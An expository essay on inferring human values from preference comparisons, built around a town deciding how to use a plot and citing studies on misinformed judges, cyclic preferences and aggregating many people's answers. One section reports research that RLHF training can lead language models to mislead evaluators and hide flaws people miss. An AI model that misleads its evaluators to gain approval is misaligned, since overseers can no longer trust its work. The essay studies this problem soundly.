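Suppose, as before, that the resident's choices between gambles give the clinic a value of 1, the park 0.7 and the car park 0. A clinic that opens and then closes, leaving a boarded-up building, is worth −0.5 to the resident. The town's clinic has a 30% chance of ending that way because its funding runs out after two years. This risk appears in the town's budget but not in the leaflet, and the resident assumes the clinic will stay open.

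| Probabilities used | Clinic plan | Park | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's | 1 | 0.7 | Clinic |
| The budget's | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55 | 0.7 | Park |

The resident chooses the clinic. Suppose the AI system has read the budget and takes this answer as ground truth, so it assumes that the resident allowed for the risk. If c is the utility of a boarded-up building, the answer implies that 0.7 × 1 + 0.3c > 0.7, so c is greater than 0. The system concludes that the resident prefers a boarded-up building to a car park.

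The result is worse if the town also asks the resident to choose between this clinic and one with permanent funding. The resident sees no difference and calls them equal, so the system solves 0.7 × 1 + 0.3c = 1 and gets c = 1. It infers that the resident doesn't mind whether the clinic closes, and therefore assigns no value to spending money on keeping it open.

These answers are sincere, consistent and stable, so testing for those qualities or asking again wouldn't reveal the problem. Another resident might know about the risk and value an empty building at 0.5, perhaps as a future community hall. That resident would also choose the clinic, valuing it at 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The choice alone doesn't show whether a resident is badly informed or has unusual tastes, just as behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their mistakes.

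To fix this by printing the risk in the leaflet, somebody has to know which missing facts matter. An AI system may know far more about an outcome than the people comparing descriptions of it.

### Modelling what the person believes

If the system had accurate information about what the resident believed, it could treat the answer as a judgement about the clinic the resident had imagined. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically and describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A system that accounted for this mistake could learn that people wanted the ball grasped, instead of learning to put the hand in front of it.

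Their model describes outcomes by features. For feature i, λᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is present in outcome x, εᵢ(o) is how strongly the person believes it is present after seeing o, and rᵢ is how much the person values it. The true value of the outcome and the value the person reports are then

G(x) = Σ λᵢ(x) × rᵢ

F(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) × rᵢ

The system observes F and has to infer G from it. Lang and Forré first assume that the system is given λ and ε exactly, so it only has to find the values r.

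For the clinic plan, suppose the two features are a working clinic and a boarded-up building. Their true strengths are 0.7 and 0.3, but the resident believes they are 1 and 0. When the resident values the plan at 1, the town therefore learns that r₁ = 1 but learns nothing about r₂. If the town separately asks about a boarded-up building, it learns that r₂ = −0.5. The system can then calculate that the plan is worth 0.55, although the resident has never judged the real plan correctly.

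Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity left after all the feedback is Λ(ker E ∩ V). The set ker E contains every change to the values r that would not affect the person's feedback, V contains the values that the designer considers possible in advance, and Λ converts feature values into outcome values. Before the town asked about the boarded-up building, any change to r₂ was in ker E. The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible outcome can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the person believed they saw. Prior knowledge can also remove it. For example, if the designer already knows how two of the values are related, the person needs to judge fewer items.

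In another example, an evaluator judges four pieces of code. The relevant features are security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a security hole, but the evaluator misses it and sees no holes in the others. The feedback is compatible with a goal that rewards security holes. Adding a fifth piece, in which the evaluator does notice a hole, rules out that goal even though the evaluator still misses the hole in the earlier piece. So people can misjudge some things, but the system has to know which things they misjudge and how.

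Lang and Forré don't expect designers to know all of this precisely. They prove that a broader model of the person's beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. However, a broader model may leave more ambiguity than the exact one. They propose future experiments that would build such models from the internal representations of large AI models.

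A designer can't get the belief model from feedback about value alone. As Lang and Forré point out, a model with a single feature called "goodness" can fit any values and any feedback, but a designer who knew how much goodness each outcome contained would already know the person's values. The designer therefore needs separate evidence about beliefs, which the town can easily get by asking the resident how likely the clinic is to close.

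### Judging behaviour by where it leads

People's beliefs about the future can affect which outcome they choose, even when they see everything that has happened so far. A year after work begins, the clinic may still be a building site, while the park would already have flowers. A resident comparing photographs from that year might choose the park if they were judging only the year itself, or the clinic if they were judging what it would lead to.

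Researchers who train robots from short clips face this problem. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula, treating the total reward in a clip as its utility.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible behaviour:

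P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(regret₁ − regret₂))

regret = V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end))

V\* is the total future reward the system can get from a situation if it does everything right from then on. This version of regret applies when actions have predictable results. A more general version removes the effects of luck, so a good decision that turns out badly still has no regret.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step before it reaches a goal. Two clips each start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In one, the robot walks towards the goal, and in the other, it walks away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the reward model predicts a 50–50 split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for walking towards the goal and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for walking away, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

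Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to find the best behaviour. Comparisons based on total reward may lack this information. For instance, adding 2 points to every step raises the total for both two-step clips by 4, so any comparison between them stays the same. But it also turns the robot's penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, so the robot would do best by never reaching the goal.

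Even error-free answers based on reward also can't show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The risk is worth taking with a prize of 11, but not with a prize of 9. In both cases, someone who compares clips of what happened will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing. The resident's ranking of the four uses had the same limitation. Answers based on regret avoid it because the person judges the decision to take the risk.

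Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching 50 people a game in which a van makes deliveries and collecting 1,812 comparisons from them. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the reward model and 0.69 for tossing a coin, which correspond to giving people's actual choices probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model was therefore better, but neither was very accurate. Systems that learned from about 18 to 90 comparisons found near-optimal behaviour more often with the regret model, and those that learned from about 180 or more always found it with either model.

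Each answer is more informative under the regret model because people need more knowledge to give it. They have to recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues expect people with less expertise to do this less reliably. The researchers deliberately made the best route in their game hard to find, and the regret model still predicted people's choices better. But their participants had learned the rules and played the game, whereas the resident has probably never run a clinic.

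### Beliefs about what the system can do

A person may know the best way to do something and still overestimate whoever has to do it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If people choose it because they expect the car to drive perfectly, the car may learn to take that road, make a mistake and drive off the cliff.

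Their model replaces the perfect driver with the one the person imagines:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(A₂ − A₁)))

A is the sum, over the clip, of how much better each action is than what the imagined driver would usually do in the same situation, with later actions counting for less. The number α measures how consistently the person answers. If the imagined driver is perfect, this is essentially the regret model.

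The ideal belief, as Dandekar and colleagues define it, is whichever belief leads people to give the answers that produce the best trained system. Suppose a person's belief about the value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ. Then

performance ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 point costs at most 10. The proof assumes that the person compares single actions without random error and that the trained system obeys every answer.

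Dandekar and colleagues also simulated people with different beliefs about how often a robot moved at random on a grid with two cliffs. These beliefs could be right or wrong. The table shows the average score after training.

| Random moves people assumed | Robot makes none | Robot makes 10% | Robot makes 30% | Robot makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
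| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best score for three of the four robots, though only narrowly for the one with 30% random moves. For the robot with 10% random moves, assuming a perfect robot gave a better score.

People's beliefs about a system's abilities seem to affect their answers. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched neither. Each pair showed two examples of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no introductory video. The analysis included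 only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

Two residents could disagree about the plot for the same reason, even if they agree about how good a working clinic would be. One thinks the town runs its services well and chooses the clinic, while the other remembers a library that the town opened and soon closed, and chooses the park.

### How accurately people judge work they cannot fully check

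If a question has a known answer, researchers can measure how often people judge responses to it correctly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a language model's answer to a reading question or programming problem was right. People judged answers from the model both before and after RLHF. On questions that both versions got wrong, the false positive rate, which is how often people accept a wrong answer, rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programming problems after RLHF, although the model had become no better at either task.

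In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the training code behind this result. When they fixed the bugs and repeated the reading experiment with a newer model, training appeared to make the model much more accurate. They did not repeat the programming experiment, but they found that the code had cut off about 35% of its prompts. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much RLHF misleads people.

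Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training for human approval gives a system an incentive to mislead. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such training leaves the errors people are least likely to notice. Suppose 20 of 100 plans for the plot have an obvious flaw and another 10 have a flaw that residents can't see. If the residents reject every plan with an obvious flaw, the share of flawed plans falls from 30% to 12.5%, but the remaining flaws are all hidden. If the hidden flaw also makes a plan look cheaper, the residents' favourite may well be one of those ten.

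People notice some bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated helpful AI advisers as less mistaken and less deceptive than other AI advisers. They also rated AI advisers overall as more persuasive and reliable than human ones, which may be partly because the AI advisers' messages were about four times as long.

Accuracy figures also need a baseline. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a test in which 30% of an AI system's answers about science news were wrong. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 70% of the time, so the researchers recorded how often people accepted answers as well as how often their judgments were correct.

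### Experts comparing safety proposals

Many important comparisons have no independently known answer against which to check people's judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such case, in which experienced researchers judged proposals for AI safety research. The paper uses human judgement as the ground truth because there was no alternative, and acknowledges that disagreement among people makes it unclear what the ground truth should be.

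Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The table shows how often they agreed, grouped by the first researcher's confidence.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
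|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%, so these experts' first impressions barely predicted what other experts would prefer. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It helped only when researchers were strongly confident, as they were in just 65 of the 353 preferences after discussion. Agreement rose to 83% when a confident researcher's scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points out of five, but only 19 comparisons met that condition.

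The final test has 92 pairs with clear preferences, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of them. These are the easiest comparisons to agree on, because the researchers had already removed most of the others. Designers who rely on people's comparisons could use the same filter, but it would leave most of their questions unanswered.

The recorded discussions also show why the experts disagreed. A language model sorted the reasons into categories:

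- Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work: 23%
- Different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility matter: 21%
- One researcher had misread the proposal: 17%
- One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work: 9%
- Both found the text confusing: 6%
- Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the original question: 5%
- Other reasons: 19%

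Misreading, confusing text, missing knowledge and different expectations together account for 55% of the disagreement, while different priorities account for 21%. If these categories are roughly right, most of the conflicting answers came from what the experts knew or believed, and a system would be wrong to treat those as differences in values.

Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a judgement is right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. The best AI model matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, which could mean that its judgement was worse or that it sometimes disagreed with them for good reasons. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead scores the choice of experiments by results. AI models and 24 human experts got the same kinds of machine learning problem and the same computing budget, and a separate AI system wrote all the code.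 The best model needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempts to reach the same results. This shows that a model can outperform experts at choosing experiments, which a score based on agreement with those experts would not reveal. It doesn't show that the model's choices in the other test were right, because these problems give quick, measurable feedback and many questions in AI safety don't.

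### Help with difficult comparisons

Designers can try to help people judge more than they could alone. One AI system might criticise another's work so that a person only has to check the criticism. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers until the disagreement comes down to a single point that a person can judge. More generally, designers can divide a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. For the plot, a budget officer could estimate the risk that the clinic will close, and the resident could compare a working clinic, a boarded-up one and a park, so that each answers only the part they know about.

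Bowkis and colleagues argue that dividing a question into smaller ones may not be enough, because some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Their example is how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Existing methods of assistance assume that one person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a question still helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and consider it an open question how often this is true in AI safety research.

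The town could have the same problem. If the chance of closure is p, the clinic plan is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5p, which equals the park's 0.7 when p is 20%. If one budget officer puts the risk at 10% and another at 30%, the clinic is better by the first estimate and the park by the second. The town then wouldn't know which to build even if the resident answered every question about values perfectly.

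## Answers that do not form an ordering

Even a resident who understood every option perfectly might violate the order premise, either by saying that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, or by having no answer for some pair.

Suppose the town can't afford a clinic, so it asks only about the other three uses. The resident says that the park would be better than housing, housing better than the car park, and the car park better than the park.

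### How a sensible rule produces a cycle

The resident may have reached these answers by a rule that seems reasonable. They care most about the cost to taxpayers, but they know the town's estimates are often wrong by several thousand dollars. If two uses differ by more than $15,000 a year, they choose the cheaper one. Otherwise they choose the more pleasant one.

| Use | Yearly cost | Pleasantness |
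|---|---|---|
| Park | $30,000 | 3 |
| Housing | $20,000 | 2 |
| Car park | $10,000 | 1 |

The park and housing differ in cost by only $10,000, as do housing and the car park, so pleasantness decides both comparisons. The park and the car park differ by $20,000, so cost decides that comparison in favor of the car park.

An employer might choose the more intelligent of two applicants unless their intelligence scores are very close, and then choose the more experienced one. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. He designed his experiment to find out whether such a rule could produce reliable cycles, not to measure how common cycles are.

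In a first session, 18 Harvard students chose between pairs of gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 in gamble a to 11/24 in gamble e, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. Tversky kept the eight students who usually chose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, but chose the better chance of winning when they compared a with e. Each of these students then chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember.

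One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight students produced cycles, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. For five of them, a statistical test rejected the explanation that they had one ordering and made random errors. In another group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the difference in probability between neighboring gambles.

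In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants. Tversky kept 15 of 36 students and spaced the applicants' scores based on each student's earlier choices. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% that random errors around an ordering would explain. One student, after seeing the cycles, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere". When Tversky explained the rule, the same student called it reasonable and recalled that they had probably used it before. This is a problem for a value learning system, because the student rejected the cycle but accepted the rule that produces it.

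### Cycles from changing preferences

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that these results don't show that anyone had cyclic preferences. Tversky's test assumes that a person has one ordering and departs from it at random. But a person could have a proper ordering every time they answer and still produce a cycle overall, if the ordering changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose the resident's ranking depends on the kind of day they have had:

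- After a quiet weekend: park, housing, car park.
- After reading about rents: housing, car park, park.
- After searching for a parking space: car park, park, housing.

If the town asks equally often on each kind of day, the park beats housing, housing beats the car park, and the car park beats the park, each two-thirds of the time.

This explanation is still testable, because no mixture of orderings can produce every set of proportions. For any three options, the proportions must satisfy

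P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The student above chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. This exceeds the limit, but could easily happen by chance with 20 answers per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the conditions together and found a significant violation for only one of Tversky's eight students. Tversky had selected all eight because they seemed likely to produce cycles.

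They also repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students, using three sets of gambles: one with updated cash prizes, a second cash set with equal expected values, and one with prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 resulting sets of answers, two violated the conditions significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it rejected about 77% of simulated data sets that came from outside the model.

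*Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who attributed the cycles they found to real intransitive preferences rather than noise. But Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any version of Tversky's rule. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce, but still recommends checking for them before deriving a ranking from pairwise choices. Experimenters can probably produce cycles by choosing the options carefully, but people's choices don't usually seem to form them.

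However, a mixture of orderings only partly helps the oracle proposal. The resident has a ranking on any given day, so the order premise holds, but the ranking changes from day to day, which violates the stability premise. The answers the town has collected therefore still form a cycle.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they can cost a person money for nothing. Suppose the town has promised the resident the park. An official offers to change the plan to the car park for $20, and the resident accepts because they prefer it. The official then charges $20 to change it to housing and another $20 to change it back to the park. The resident has paid $60 for what they already had, and the official can repeat the same trades.

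Someone who knew about all three offers would see this coming. They would know that accepting housing would lead them to pay again for the park, so they would stop at the car park. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore gives a version that works on people who plan ahead. The resident knows from the start that the official will make up to three offers, and that accepting one ends the process:

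1. Pay $20 to keep the park.
2. If the resident refuses, switch to housing for free.
3. If they refuse again, switch to the car park for free.

If the resident refuses all three offers, they keep the park and pay nothing. But suppose they reason backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, they would take the car park, since they prefer it to the park. The second offer is therefore a choice between housing and the car park, and they would take housing. That makes the first offer a choice between housing and a park that costs $20. If $20 is a small enough sum, they still prefer the park, so they pay for what they could have kept for free.

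The resident might object that paying for a park they could have had for free is a worse outcome than paying the same price when there was no free alternative. If it is also worse than housing, they would refuse the first offer. As with the Allais paradox, describing outcomes this finely could justify any choices. Gustafsson therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them, and argues that it does in this case.

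Under that principle, the argument depends on a value judgement about which differences a person may reasonably care about. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice may feel that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but sensible when the alternative is Rome. His preferences form a cycle only if staying at home counts as the same outcome in both cases.

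According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome thinks that a fully described option can't become better or worse merely because of what someone compares it with. If the comparison changes the option, the description should include the change. This protects transitivity but doesn't settle which descriptions are acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory can't settle this either, because it assumes that the description already contains everything relevant to the person. Designers must therefore make a normative assumption about which differences matter before they can say whether a set of answers contains a cycle.

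### Two ways to repair a cycle

If the designers decide that the resident's answers do contain a cycle, the money pump is a reason to remove it but doesn't show which answer to change. Repeating the questions may not show this either. If the town asks about each pair three times and the winner of each pair gets two of the three answers, every winner has the same margin of 1.

One repair looks for the utilities whose differences come closest to the margins, by minimising

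(u(park) − u(housing) − 1)² + (u(housing) − u(car park) − 1)² + (u(car park) − u(park) − 1)²

When the data cover every pair and each pair counts equally, an option's utility is the sum of its margins, counting losses as negative, divided by the number of options. The park wins one comparison by 1 and loses one by 1, so its utility is (1 − 1)/3 = 0. Housing and the car park also have a utility of 0, for the same reason. Mathematicians call this method Hodge ranking. It separates the margins into a part consistent with a ranking and a circular part, and in this example the margins are entirely circular.

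Another repair is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. If the margins are equal, three rankings tie, and the town would have to choose among them arbitrarily. But suppose the town asks four times about each of the first two pairs in the cycle, and the park and housing each win 3–1, while the car park still beats the park 2–1. The margins are now 2, 2 and 1.

| Ranking | Answers contradicted, margins 1, 1, 1 | Answers contradicted, margins 2, 2, 1 |
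|---|---|---|
| Park, housing, car park | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Housing, car park, park | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Car park, park, housing | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 |

The other three possible rankings contradict more answers in both cases. With unequal margins, the best ranking is therefore park, housing, car park. Least squares gives the same order:

- Park: (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3
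- Housing: (2 − 2)/3 = 0
- Car park: (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

The fitted gap between the park and housing is only 1/3, although the margin was 2. Each of the three margins contains a circular part of 5/3 that the ranking doesn't explain. The ranking accounts for only about 7% of the sum of the squared margins, and a town couldn't tell this from the final order alone.

Different methods of turning inconsistent answers into a ranking can disagree. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives an example with four options in which A beats B by 15, C beats A by 25, A beats D by 8, B beats C by 5, B beats D by 2, and D beats C by 6. The ranking A, B, D, C reverses only one result, C's win over A, but that is the largest win. If designers count the size of each reversal, the best ranking is C, A, B, D, which reverses two results with a total of 11. Least squares gives a third ranking, C, A, D, B. All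 three rankings come from the same answers, so choosing a method is a further normative assumption.

The repairs also differ in how much computing they need. Least squares takes a few sums here. Finding the ranking with the smallest total of reversals is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large set of options. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, though some methods don't need to check each one. Liu and colleagues give a fast exact method for the special case where two numbers for each option determine the strength of every comparison, instead of the single number in a Bradley–Terry model.

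### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong's plan for building a utility function from simple comparisons expects people's preferences to be incomplete and contradictory. Armstrong calls the comparisons partial preferences, because each covers only one respect in which two situations differ and holds everything else fixed. "I wish I were rich" is a partial preference, and so is "a cheaper plan would be better". The plan has four main steps:

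1. Find the partial preferences in people's mental models, for example by asking simple hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change what people want, and estimate how strongly they hold each one.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to cover every possible outcome, but only in the respect it concerns.
3. Put the groups on a common scale, weight them and add them up.
4. Adjust the weights to reflect people's preferences about their own preferences, such as "I want to be more generous".

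The resident's cycle came from switching between two partial preferences, one for pleasant uses and one for cheap ones. Suppose the system scores the park, housing and the car park 3, 2 and 1 for pleasantness, and 1, 2 and 3 for cheapness. If pleasantness has a weight of 0.6 and cheapness 0.4, the totals are 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, so the park is best. If the resident said they wanted to worry less about money, the system would increase the weight on pleasantness. The totals can't form a cycle, but swapping the two weights would make the car park best.

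Armstrong chose a utility function as the final product mainly because it is more stable than other kinds of goal when an AI system modifies itself. Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, and hopes that many ways of combining the preferences would avoid disaster.

Charlie Steiner likes this outline more than most proposals for value learning, but thinks people would have to design too many of its parts by hand. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Steiner compares it to early work on image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features that larger models later learned for themselves. Much of the difficulty may also lie in the first step, since the system has to identify both the preference and the mental model behind it. The fourth step relies on what people say about how to reason, and Steiner warns that they often recommend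 things that would be disastrous if a system carried them out.

A commenter suggests a simpler method. The system finds every reasonable way to generalise from people's answers, constructs cases where these generalisations disagree, and asks people about those cases. Steiner doubts that the answers would be good enough, because people contradict themselves about unfamiliar situations and may not have thought about them for long enough. This objection applies equally to the oracle proposal, which asks the same people to compare whole futures.

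### Options a person cannot rank

A person may also have no preference between two outcomes without considering them equally good. Suppose the resident can't say whether the park or housing would be better. If they consider the two equally good, a small improvement to the park should make it the better option. The town then offers to add a drinking fountain to the park. The resident agrees that this would make the park better, but still can't say whether it would be better than housing. So the park and housing weren't equally good to the resident, and neither was better. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument for incomparable options.

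This isn't conclusive, because the resident may have an exact preference without knowing what it is, and a fountain might be too small a change to remove their doubt. But their uncertainty could also remain after they have learned everything relevant about both plans. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no universal scale of value. In their example, a university chooses between a candidate with better research and a candidate with better teaching. Each quality has its own scale, but nothing converts citations into teaching scores. Walasek and Brown admit that the absence of a common scale is hard to prove, but argue that it would make some inconsistencies in people's choices less surprising.

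A forced choice hides all this, because if the town makes the resident pick either the park or housing, it will record a preference whether or not the resident has one. Repeating the question may give a 50–50 split, but this could mean either that the two are equal or that the resident can't compare them. Suppose the resident also chooses the park with a fountain over the plain park 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would give the plain park and housing the same utility, and so predict that the park with a fountain will also beat housing 95% of the time. If the resident still splits 50–50 between those two, the prediction is badly wrong, but the town will discover this only if it asks the resident to compare them.

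Forced choices can produce false cycles. Someone who compares three options in pairs by tossing a coin each time has a 25% chance of producing a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say that they are indifferent, and think it unrealistic to assume that everyone has a strict preference between gambles with complicated trade-offs. Designers would need a separate answer for "I can't compare these", since people who are indifferent would be happy to let the system choose, while people who can't compare two options may want to think further.

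Treating incomparable options as equal can also do harm. The system might replace the park that has a fountain with housing, since the resident has no objection, and later replace the housing with the plain park for the same reason. The resident would then have something they consider worse than what they started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses money pumps to defend completeness as well, but a system could also avoid this loss by remembering which options it had given up.

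According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers don't think rationality requires complete preferences, and most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill the gaps without contradicting themselves. A learning system could likewise keep every ranking that fits the resident's answers and act only where these rankings agree. If the resident can't compare the park with housing but prefers both to the car park, the town can at least reject the car park.

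### When several people answer

Even if each resident has a complete and consistent ranking, the town's combined answers may not form one. Suppose three residents hold the rankings that one resident held on three kinds of day:

- Resident 1: park, housing, car park.
- Resident 2: housing, car park, park.
- Resident 3: car park, park, housing.

The park beats housing by two votes to one, housing beats the car park by two to one, and the car park beats the park by two to one. If the town votes on two uses first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

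The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to one person's values. If those values have no common scale, each one gives only a ranking of the options, like a voter's ballot, so combining them can produce the same kinds of inconsistency.

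### Pooled answers and average utility

Majority cycles need at least three options, but pooled answers can mislead the town even when there are only two. Suppose the clinic is affordable after all, and 100 residents compare it with the park. Sixty favour the clinic by 2 units of utility and 40 favour the park by 4. If everyone's units are the same size, the park is better on average by 0.4:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

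If each resident answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, the clinic's supporters choose it 88% of the time and the park's supporters choose it 1.8% of the time. The clinic wins about 54% of all comparisons:

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers gives the clinic a score 0.14 higher than the park's. The error arises because the logistic curve flattens at the extremes. Someone who strongly favours the park already chooses it almost every time, so caring even more barely changes their answers. If the 40 residents favoured the park by 8 instead of 4, the average would move to 2 in favour of the park, but the clinic would still win 53% of comparisons.

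In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a different way to fit the answers. Standard training penalises a model according to the probability it gave each answer. The sign estimator instead chooses the utilities that put the two options in the right order most often, regardless of the probabilities. The researchers prove that with enough data it recovers the order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that a difference in one direction is as common as an equal difference in the other.

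The town's residents don't satisfy this condition. Compared with the average, 60 of them are 2.4 units more favourable to the clinic and 40 are 3.6 units less favourable. The sign estimator would therefore follow the 54% majority and choose the clinic, as the standard method does. If 50 residents favoured the clinic by 2.6 units and 50 favoured the park by 3.4, the average would be the same but the differences from it would be symmetric. The clinic would win only 48% of comparisons, and both methods would correctly choose the park.

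With only two options, the two methods always choose the same winner. The sign estimator can help when one set of weights has to explain many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested it, without requiring symmetry, on simulated people based on real survey respondents. In that test, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no method can recover the average from anonymous answers in every case. In the town example, if all 100 residents favoured the clinic by 0.14, it would also win about 54% of comparisons, but it would now be better on average. The data would be the same as before, but the town would need a different decision.

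Knowing which answers came from the same person helps to tell the two towns apart. If each resident answers twice, the two answers match about 86% of the time in the divided town, but only about 50% of the time in the town where everyone has the same weak preference. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people disagree, then correct the standard method for this. The correction is only approximate. Given the divided town's true average and spread, it predicts that the clinic will win 61% of comparisons, when it actually wins 54%. But unlike the standard model, it allows the park to have the higher average while the clinic wins most comparisons.

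Shirali and colleagues also describe a method that gives the right result with enough data, if every type of person judges every pair. It uses only the cases where all the types agree. The town could use a similar method by asking groups of three clinic supporters and two park supporters, to match the 60–40 split. All five would choose the park e² (about 7.4) times as often as all five would choose the clinic. The logarithm of this ratio is 2, and dividing it by five gives the correct average of 0.4 in favour of the park. But the groups would be unanimous only about once in 540 attempts, and the town would need to know in advance which type each resident was.

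Another solution is to ask each person the same question many times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats the best methods need grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average utilities. They assume that the designers know how consistently people answer, and that repeated answers are independent. For someone who chooses the clinic W times out of d, one of their methods estimates the gap as

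(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

where a sum with no terms counts as zero. The estimate is then averaged over everyone. With one answer per person, this just follows the majority, so it favours the clinic. In the town's example, the expected result first favours the park at 12 answers per person, and then by less than 0.01, so the town would need far more than 100 residents to detect the difference. Further repeats bring the estimate closer to 0.4.

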